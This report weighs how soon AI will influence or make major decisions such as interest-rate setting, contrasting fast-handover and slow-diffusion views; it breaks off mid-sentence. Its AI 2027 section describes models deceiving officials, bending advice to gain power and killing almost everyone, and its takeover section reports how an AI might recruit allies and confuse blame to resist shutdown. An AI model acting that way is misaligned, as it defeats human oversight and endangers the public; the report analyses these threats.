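# How soon AI will shape major economic and political decisions

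## What it means for AI to shape a major decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply analysis, drafts and ranked options to investors, central banks, ministries and armed forces. Among people who study or build these systems, some expect AI to make major economic and political decisions within a few years, while others expect institutions to take decades to reach that point. Others think AI can steer such decisions through advice alone, well before any law gives it the power to decide. The dispute is partly about wording, because "AI makes decisions at the central bank" can mean either that economists there read machine-written summaries or that a machine sets the interest rate.

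### Major and routine decisions

In this report, a major decision is a choice that binds many people or moves large sums of money, leaves the decision-maker discretion, and is hard to reverse. Discretion means that the rules and facts together do not determine the answer, so two competent people with the same information could properly choose differently.

Setting a country's interest rate is a clear example of a major decision. In Britain, the Monetary Policy Committee of the Bank of England, the central bank, sets the rate, which affects what households pay on mortgages and what firms pay to borrow. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, as Parliament first passed it, the members present decide by vote, at least six must attend, and the chair has a second, casting vote if they tie. Parliament evidently expected people looking at the same figures to disagree. The committee can change course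 at its next meeting, but it cannot undo the loans people took out or the hiring firms put off in the meantime. It also makes few decisions, since a 2016 amendment, which the legal database Better Regulation reproduces, replaced monthly meetings with eight a year.

Approving one benefit claim is a much smaller decision. The *Social Security Act 1998*, from the same year, allows a computer to make a benefit decision as long as someone is responsible for its operation. A Scottish government web page, *automated decision making*, describes automatic awards of two Best Start Grants, payments to low-income families with young children. A computer checks that the family already receives another benefit, the Scottish Child Payment, and meets the award criteria, then makes the award unless the family has opted out. Caseworkers handle manual applications. Each award involves one family and a modest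 sum, the criteria require little judgment, and an official can correct a mistake.

German law makes much the same distinction. An authority may fully automate an administrative decision only if a specific legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion in the matter, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain in *Germany* (2026). They contrast tax assessment, which consists largely of routine measures, with police law, where officials must examine each situation because their decisions can seriously restrict people's rights.

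Small decisions can add up. A computer that handles a million claims makes a million routine decisions, but choosing its criteria and letting it run without caseworkers are major decisions because they affect every claimant. In the Scottish case, people made those major decisions.

### Language models, agents and decision support

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such models with older rule-based systems, which follow scripts that programmers wrote in advance. A rule-based system is enough to check whether someone meets the criteria for benefits, so a machine can make a final decision without being especially advanced.

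An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and takes actions, whereas a plain chatbot only gives answers. An agent might collect a month of price data, run a forecast, write up the result and send it to a committee. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term. Of the two leading AI companies it quotes, OpenAI emphasises independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and tool use.

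Decision support is any use of AI in which a human still makes the formal choice. The AI may prepare the file, forecast what will happen or suggest an answer. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities already use decision-support systems in many fields but have barely used fully automated ones.

### Five levels of influence

AI can play a smaller or larger part in a decision, and engineers have graded degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by separating four stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), since a machine may do nearly all of one stage and none of another. The five levels below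 adapt this work to institutions. The right-hand column gives the nearest steps of the ten-level scale, in the plain wording of *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard.

| Level of influence | What the AI does | Nearest steps on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informs | Gathers and summarises facts, without a recommendation | None: the scale starts from options for action |
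| 2. Advises or drafts | Recommends a course or writes a text, which people weigh against other advice | Offers a set of alternatives, or suggests one |
| 3. Ranks options or sets the default | Orders or narrows the choice, or puts forward the option that people then confirm | Narrows the selection to a few, or acts once the user approves |
| 4. Decides unless a human objects | Makes a choice that takes effect if nobody stops it | Gives the user a limited time to veto |
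| 5. Decides alone | Makes the choice and puts it into effect | Acts, and tells the user afterwards or not at all |

The match is loose. On the older scale, a single suggestion counts as more automation than a shortlist. Inside an institution, though, the shortlist may matter more, because a committee can reject one adviser's suggestion but may never see the options a shortlist left out.

The committee of an imaginary central bank meets to set the interest rate. At level 1, a language model summarizes the latest figures on prices, wages and lending in ten pages, and the members form their own views. The summary still has some influence, because members are less likely to discuss a figure it omits. At level 2, the system also recommends raising the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, gives reasons and drafts the public statement. The committee weighs this recommendation against separate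 advice from the bank's economists.

At level 3, the system scores three options (no change, a quarter-point rise, a half-point rise) against the bank's inflation target, and the top-ranked option becomes the motion before the committee. Members can still vote for anything, but a member who wants a different option now has to argue against the ranking.

At level 4, the committee has to act to block a change rather than to make one. The system posts a new rate on Monday, and the rate takes effect on Thursday unless a majority of the committee objects, so a divided or distracted committee accepts it by default. At level 5, the system reads the data, sets the rate and announces it, and the committee members learn the result when everyone else does.

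At the Bank of England, the first three levels would leave the committee's vote in place. Levels 4 and 5 would conflict with the legal requirement that members decide by vote, so Parliament would have to change the law to allow them.

A system does not move up the levels just by becoming more capable. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how far an agent acts without its user, and can do so independently of how capable the agent is. Their scale describes the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, rather than the agent's influence over a decision. An agent at the top of their scale could compile the ten-page summary unsupervised and still only inform the committee.

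For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA's standard recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option. A central bank that followed this advice would rule out levels 4 and 5. The FAA wrote the standard for aviation systems in 2003, long before language models, and it offers guidance about good design and doesn't predict what institutions will do.

### Authority, influence and adoption

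Decision authority is the recognised power to make a choice binding, regardless of who did the analysis. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) uses a similar definition for research teams and adds that formal authority can differ from effective influence, because whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, draws on a distinction the economists Aghion and Tirole made in 1997 between formal authority, which is decision rights on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. Park argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output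 even against other evidence, would strengthen the effect.

Legal rules show that influence can exist without formal authority, and formal authority without influence. Under Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, when a computer program takes certain administrative actions, the law treats the responsible person as having taken them, and that person may replace the program's decision if it was incorrect. The program can thus work at level 5 while an office-holder keeps the authority.

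The European Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, a German company that sells credit scores. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank makes the formal decision. But according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if it largely determines the refusal. They also report the objection that the court replaced a fairly objective question, whether any human took part, with the question of how much the human contributed, which can be hard to prove. It is hard to tell level 2 from level 3 for the same reason, since the software may be identical and the difference lies in how people use it.

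This is also why adoption figures, which measure the share of people or organisations that use AI, reveal little about its influence on decisions. A ministry in which every official uses a chatbot to tidy letters has complete adoption, but AI has almost no influence on its policy. A fund whose manager confirms investments picked by one AI system may count as a single user in a survey, even though the AI works at level 3. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reserves the word "delegation" for taking an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Most of the studies it cites measure intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use. Few observe whether people relied on the AI, and the paper concludes that nobody yet knows how common delegation is.

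Forecasts should also name the institution, the level and the date, so that they can be checked. "AI will run monetary policy by 2035" is impossible to score, because a supporter could point to level 2 at one bank and a critic to the absence of level 5 at another. A checkable forecast would be that, by the end of 2032, the Bank of England will put into effect rates that an AI system has chosen unless the committee votes them down. An observer could easily check this, because Parliament would have to amend the Act first. A forecast about level 3 is harder to judge, because someone would have to see the committee's papers and count how often members departed from the ranking. Two forecasters who seem to disagree may both be right if one expects level 2 almost everywhere by 2028 and the other expects level 5 at no central bank before 2050.

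### Which institutions might hand over decisions early

Time pressure, a large volume of decisions, measurable results and few legal barriers might lead an institution to move to level 4 or 5 sooner than others. This is a hypothesis that needs to be tested against evidence from actual institutions.

Time pressure and volume have a similar effect. When a decision cannot wait for a meeting, or when thousands arrive each day, the person who must approve each one becomes the bottleneck. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that under either condition, a system's nominal human supervisor can become a rubber stamp. There is some historical evidence for the role of volume. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, German authorities began automating in the 1960s with routine mass procedures in finance, social benefits and personnel management. They also report that German law now bans fully automating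 discretionary decisions, a legal bar that covers most major decisions.

The case for measurable results rests more on theory. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an AI needs an objective that its owner can define and put into digital form. They then model an organisation that gives the final say either to an employee or to an AI, while the other one advises. The AI finds the organisation's best option, worth *B*, with probability *E*. The employee finds an option with probability *e*, but favours one worth only *αB* to the organisation, where *α* is at most 1. The organisation's expected gain is then:

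- with the employee in charge, *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*
- with the AI in charge, *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If the employee worked equally hard under both arrangements, the AI arrangement would be better by *eE*(1 − *α*)*B*, which is never negative. But the employee works less hard under the AI arrangement, because their findings matter less often and they have less reason to look for them. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

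Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 100, *E* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.9. An employee in charge who succeeds 60% of the time yields 74. Putting the AI in charge would yield 77 if the employee kept working as hard, but 68 if the employee made less effort and succeeded only 40% of the time. An organisation can therefore have good reason to keep a human in charge even when the AI's choices match its interests better.

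The model also assumes that everyone knows *E*, the AI's rate of success. An auditor can estimate *E* for benefit claims by rechecking a sample against the rules, but nobody can do the same for interest rate decisions. That would require observing how the economy would have turned out under a different interest rate. A track record would also build up slowly, with eight decisions a year.

Judging by these features, machines will probably decide benefit claims long before they set interest rates. Most major decisions will probably be handed over late, because they involve discretion, which makes results hard to score and tends to attract legal bars on automation. The most likely exceptions are large decisions that people must make very quickly. Under the hypothesis, levels 1 to 3 need not come late, because they don't require a change in who decides.

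The British benefits system makes a large volume of decisions under written rules, and the law has allowed computers to make them since 1998. Yet the Department for Work and Pensions told the legal reform charity JUSTICE, for its report *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, that it automates only processing steps, not decisions. By the department's own account, then, volume and legal permission were not enough to lead to automated decisions. Public trust, which is not among the four features, may also matter. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute part of Germany's slow progress to citizens' deep distrust of how the state handles their personal information.

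## The view that AI will make major decisions within a few years

Some researchers expect competition to overcome the kind of caution that keeps British officials deciding benefit claims a computer could lawfully decide. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI capability is rising fast and will soon match or exceed that of skilled people in the analysis behind major decisions.
2. AI advice will then be better, faster and cheaper than human advice.
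3. Institutions that defer to AI will beat rivals that insist on thinking each choice through themselves.
4. Institutions will therefore hand over decisions one after another, even if none of them wants the overall result.

An investment fund that takes a day to check each recommendation from its AI system loses money if its competitors act on the same recommendations within a minute. Every fund might prefer that they all take the day, but competition pushes each of them to act faster. This pressure doesn't require anyone to trust AI with power, or AI systems to seek it.

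Some evidence supports the first two premises. The length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every few months, and their judgment has improved too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which the AI company Anthropic measured whether its model, Claude, could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next experiment is a narrower problem than choosing an interest rate, and researchers usually find out fairly soon whether they chose well.

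### AI companies as an early case

Companies that build AI may be the first to hand over large decisions to it. They compete directly with one another, they can use new models before anyone else, and computers can check much of their work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

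This is a steep rise for six months, but it is one company's estimate of its own work. The estimate is based on ratings from Claude models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

It is also unclear how much choice "leading" involves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The sessions ended four months before the August estimate, so this division of decisions may have changed since.

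The major decisions at an AI company include which model to train, how to divide billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and whether to release a model that might be dangerous. Even when Claude plans a research project from start to finish, it rarely makes decisions of this kind. A company could automate nearly all its research and still leave the major decisions to its executives and board, though they would depend heavily on AI systems for the facts.

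### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI model to help build the next. By June 2027, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. AI goes from running the company's research to shaping its other decisions, and then the government's decisions. The right-hand column below gives the nearest level of influence.

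| Date in the scenario | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | A model called Agent-4 controls much of OpenBrain's daily operation, including its cybersecurity | 4 or 5, for daily operations |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against its developers | People decide |
| December 2027 | Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress can consult its successor, Agent-5 | 2 |
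| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations | 3, and close to 5 in practice |
| Later in 2028 | AI acts as central planner in special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules | 5, within the zones |

Agent-5 spreads through government because officials compete with one another. Some refuse to use it and lose out to rivals who do. Most of the others come to rely on it so heavily that losing access would feel disabling. Formal authority hardly changes outside the special zones.

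In one ending, Agent-5 has goals its developers did not intend, and it adjusts its advice to gain power. In 2030 a successor model kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and the company builds a more transparent model. In February 2028 that model's successor, Safer-3, sets out three strategies towards China: do nothing, race ahead or make a deal. The President consults human advisers and the committee, then chooses to race.

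The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has revised its dates several times. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

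The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive at some point in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much, although the group is calling for a pause.

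All these dates concern what AI will be able to do. An AI system that could do a central banker's job in December 2027 would not change who votes on interest rates. The group's record on political responses is also weaker. In the scenario, China begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 and starts merging the work of its leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concluded in August that this had probably not happened. The group's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown as predicted on the survey measure it had chosen. Two misses are a small sample, but both concern how people and governments react to AI, which a forecast of handover depends on.

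### How the economy and the state could stop needing people

The AI in *AI 2027* schemes for power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even without such scheming. It gives two reasons why economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do. People steer both deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need human work and thought to function, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it.

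In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending equals around 70% of output. Firms pay people because they need their work. People then spend the money on what they want, so production follows human wants without anyone planning it.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply than people, firms pay less in wages and households have less to spend. Producing for households becomes less profitable than producing for AI-driven businesses. Strikes and boycotts also become less effective, because employers can replace strikers with more copies of an AI system and consumers account for a smaller share of spending.

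Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over decisions as well as labour to AI. AI systems would eventually make better and faster choices about investment and supply chains, so a company that kept strict human oversight would fall behind. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to invest in learning it, so fewer people can do the work later.

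People might live comfortably on investments or government payments while losing their say over what the economy is for. In a worse scenario, AI-driven businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities would become hard to afford.

States have depended on their citizens in a similar way, for labour, taxes and military service, and even autocrats need the public to tolerate them. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed rulers to share power. Governments had a reason to build schools when they needed educated workers, and to extend political rights when they needed motivated soldiers.

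A state that funded itself by taxing AI profits, and used AI for its administration and defence, would have much less incentive to respond to its citizens. Elections could continue, but citizens would have less to withhold from a government that ignored them.

People also could not count on the state to protect their place in the economy. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make the companies even richer.

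The argument depends on AI replacing human thought in all areas. Kulveit and colleagues explain that labour's share of output survived a century of automation because earlier machines did not do this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If AI remained poor at even a few essential kinds of work, people who could do that work would keep some bargaining power.

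The process could also take much longer than a few years. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated institutions that rely more and more on AI. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern decays beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These numbers come from a mathematical model, and nobody has observed an institution go through the whole process. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reason to expect handover, but it gives little indication of when handover would happen.

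### Takeover and voluntary handover

Some of the most alarming short-term predictions concern a different event, an AI takeover. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works to make advanced AI serve human interests, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hopes it is lower because governments may intervene.

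A week later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would exist within a year.

In a voluntary handover, an institution decides to rely on AI and can still reverse that decision. A central bank that let AI set its interest rate could go back to a committee vote. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation becomes a permanent loss of control only if people also lose every realistic way to reverse it, such as replacing the system or reforming the institution.

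An AI system would not need people's permission to take over. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano described how an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government then tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

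A handover can make a takeover easier. In AI 2027, officials trust Agent-5, and its successor later turns on them. But each can happen without the other, so Christiano's estimate is not a forecast that institutions will hand over their decisions. Someone could accept it and still expect every central bank committee to be voting as usual the week before a takeover.

### People who welcome a larger role for AI

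Others think AI could improve public decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could make legal decisions more impartial, help citizens find common ground and improve public services. His argument is mainly for better decision support, since he did not propose replacing judges. By September 2026 he was also calling on AI companies to coordinate the pace of development.

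*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) gives this view some support. In the experiment, an AI system collected people's opinions on political and social questions, drafted a group statement and revised it in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and found them clearer and less biased. The experiment didn't test whether such statements lead to better policies.

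Good results would tempt people to give AI more authority, but they might not show that doing so was safe, because a patient, untrustworthy system could match a trustworthy one's record for years. In the scenario AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-5 deceives people while handling mass job losses so skilfully that they are happy to be replaced.

Sahoo objects for a different reason. AI may help public forums by processing information and pointing out consequences, but Sahoo argues that people should make the most important choices themselves, even if AI would choose better, because a society that stops deliberating forgets how to do it. This will seem wasteful to anyone who cares only about the quality of each decision, but it makes more sense to someone who wants people to be able to take over again if the AI fails.

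### Institutions without direct rivals

The third premise, that institutions which defer to AI will outcompete those that don't, is the weakest, because many major decisions belong to institutions that have no competitors. No competitor can take over setting Britain's interest rate if the Bank of England is slow to adopt AI. The Department for Work and Pensions doesn't compete for claimants either, which may help explain why it has left benefit decisions to people for so long.

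Competition can still affect such institutions through the people inside them. Ministers compete for promotion and parties compete for votes, much as the officials in AI 2027 compete with one another. But this competition mostly rewards people for getting good advice. A minister can use AI to win an argument in cabinet and still make the final decision, and handing over that decision would mean losing much of what ministers compete for.

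Sahoo argues that institutions may cut out human judgment because it is slow and expensive, even when they face no rival. That is plausible for an agency that handles millions of claims, but much less so for a committee that sets interest rates, since its members' salaries are tiny compared with the losses from a bad decision.

Speed may be a stronger reason to let AI make decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that financial markets could become too fast for people to take part in. If AI systems could drain a bank's deposits within minutes, even a regulator, which has no competitors, might need an AI system that could act before officials had time to meet.

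Most major decisions leave enough time for people to review an AI's advice. A committee that sets interest rates eight times a year has about 46 days for each decision, so a full day of discussion uses roughly 2% of the interval. It could take advice from the best AI available and lose almost nothing by voting on it. By contrast, a trading firm chasing a price gap that lasts a second would miss the opportunity if it waited for a person to approve the trade.

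Even direct competition doesn't always favour companies that give AI the final say, because employees who lose it may put in less effort, as in the model by Athey and colleagues. It may also take a long time for market results to show which approach works. If one company lets an AI system decide on acquisitions, another leaves them to its board, and each makes one large acquisition every five years, it could take decades to tell which decided better.

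## The view that institutions will take decades to hand over decisions

People who expect institutions to change slowly can still accept the rapid gains in capability that the fast view starts from, and can expect AI to match skilled people within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, separates the speed of diffusion (how fast a technology spreads once it exists) from the speed of technical progress.

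The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, not to call it minor, and they expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

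### From a new model to a changed institution

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which its use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adapt.

At a central bank, these stages could be years apart. An AI company trains a model that forecasts inflation well. A software firm then has to build it into a tool that can handle the bank's confidential data. The bank's economists have to learn when the tool is wrong. Finally, the bank has to decide whether to change who prepares the committee's papers, and Parliament would have to decide whether to change who votes on the committee. A better model speeds up the first stage but may not speed up the last by much.

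Narayanan's slides, which share the title of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, give reasons for delay at every stage. Products need to be reliable as well as capable, people take time to learn new tools, and organisations and laws have to adapt. An AI system can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Narayanan's main example of a forecast that ignored these delays is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that projections show the profession growing for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

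### High-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately, and they expect AI to spread more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Part of the reason is that developers need experience from real use to make a system safe, but they can't allow wide use until it is safe. Narayanan gives this as one reason self-driving cars took decades.

The same problem would be worse for many major decisions, because a car company can learn from millions of journeys, while a central bank makes only a few interest rate decisions a year.

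The software company Epic sells a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, a study in a medical journal found that the tool performed poorly. But 170 hospitals and care providers had started using it since 2017, and it did not need a review by the US Food and Drug Administration first. The case is a good argument for adopting AI slowly in medicine, but it is also evidence that institutions sometimes adopt it quickly. Hospitals probably found the tool easier to adopt because it only advised doctors, so they could install it without changing who made the diagnosis.

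### Control by choice and by law

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing part of many jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. This is partly a prediction and partly advice. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems, so a better design can't remove them. For example, the law reserves the vote on British interest rates for committee members.

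Institutions can also be slow to change without anyone having chosen it. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. An air traffic authority, like a central bank, has no competitors pushing it to change.

Narayanan says governments have to balance "hasty adoption" against "runaway bureaucracy", and asks whether their legitimacy comes from competence or procedure. If it comes from competence, they have a reason to hand over decisions once AI makes better ones than they do. But better decisions aren't enough if legitimacy comes from procedure, because citizens may accept a tax rise from an elected parliament that they would reject from a machine with a better record.

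A forecast that relies on people choosing to keep control will fail if they choose otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, writing in the guide that human choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could lead people to give up control even if they would prefer to keep it.

How much control people would have in practice is also unclear. In a July 2026 interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan predicted that AI would do any task people can specify precisely, and that people would keep the work they can't, such as figuring out what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". Major decisions mostly belong in this second group because they involve discretion.

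Yet a critic's post, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, describes another interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI systems that act as oracles. If that reading is fair, then even on the slow view, AI could settle most of a company's major decisions while a person keeps the authority to make them.

### What has changed since 2025

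Narayanan has become more open to one exception. In the September 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said their thesis would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers this a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design.

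In a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as self-improvement. He kept his forecast, arguing that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and said he was not very worried about self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that ordinary progress in AI shouldn't change their minds, and it hasn't. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they told new converts to their thesis that it had never depended on AI progress slowing down, and that the converts had misunderstood it. By the same logic, a breakthrough the next day would not have been a reason to reject the thesis.

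### How long factories took to use electricity well

The electrification of factories is the standard historical example of a long delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and factories began installing electric motors later that decade. A typical factory had a single steam engine or water wheel that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft, according to You On AI's *The Electric Motor Transition*.

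This captured only a fraction of the benefit. Machines still had to stand where the shaft could drive them, even if that meant carrying materials back and forth across the building. The whole shaft also had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. But this required new buildings, and engineers and managers who knew how to plan them. An owner whose steam-powered factory still ran well had little reason to tear it down.

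The economic historian Paul David traced the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and electrification began to raise manufacturing productivity noticeably in the 1920s, about four decades after Edison's station opened. A blog essay on David's paper, *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, suggests that productivity growth may be slow today for the same reason, so it may not mean that AI is overhyped.

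Steam power was also slow to bring gains. An IMF article (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much, and the full benefits required moving workers into factories.

A central bank that adds an AI-written summary to its committee's papers is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shaft. The meetings, members and vote stay the same. Letting an AI system set interest rates would be more like rebuilding the factory. The comparison therefore supports expecting a long delay before AI reaches levels 4 and 5, where it makes the choice itself. It gives much less reason to expect a delay at levels 1 to 3, which don't require such reorganization.

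The delay at the higher levels may be longer than the comparison suggests. Factory owners made more money once they had rebuilt their factories, whereas committee members who handed over their votes would lose most of their role.

### What economists expect

Many economists give similar historical reasons for expecting modest effects from AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several partners, surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

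Respondents forecast how the US economy would perform under three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. The scenarios covered only AI's capabilities, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation or other obstacles could delay its use.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median economist's forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
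|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Handles almost all such jobs that would take five days, and helps run laboratories | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but their median growth forecast across all scenarios was only 2.5% a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the recent average of 2.4%. In a talk described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen similarly argues that AI will raise growth only from about 2% to 2.5% because of human bottlenecks.

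Even if AI progressed rapidly, experts overall expected annual economic growth of only about 4% by 2050. The median forecast was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. Growth of 4% would roughly match the American boom of 1951 to 1973, far below the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed.

In the forecast most relevant to institutions, the median economist expected that if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, generative AI would assist with only 24% of working hours that year, rising to 62% by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, political instability, and shortages of energy and chips.

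### Why the forecasts differ

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring the variance, or spread, of the growth forecasts and dividing it into parts. If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario that occurs, then:

- Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

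The first term is the average spread that remains once the scenario is known. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will occur. They then divided each term into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement between them. For growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

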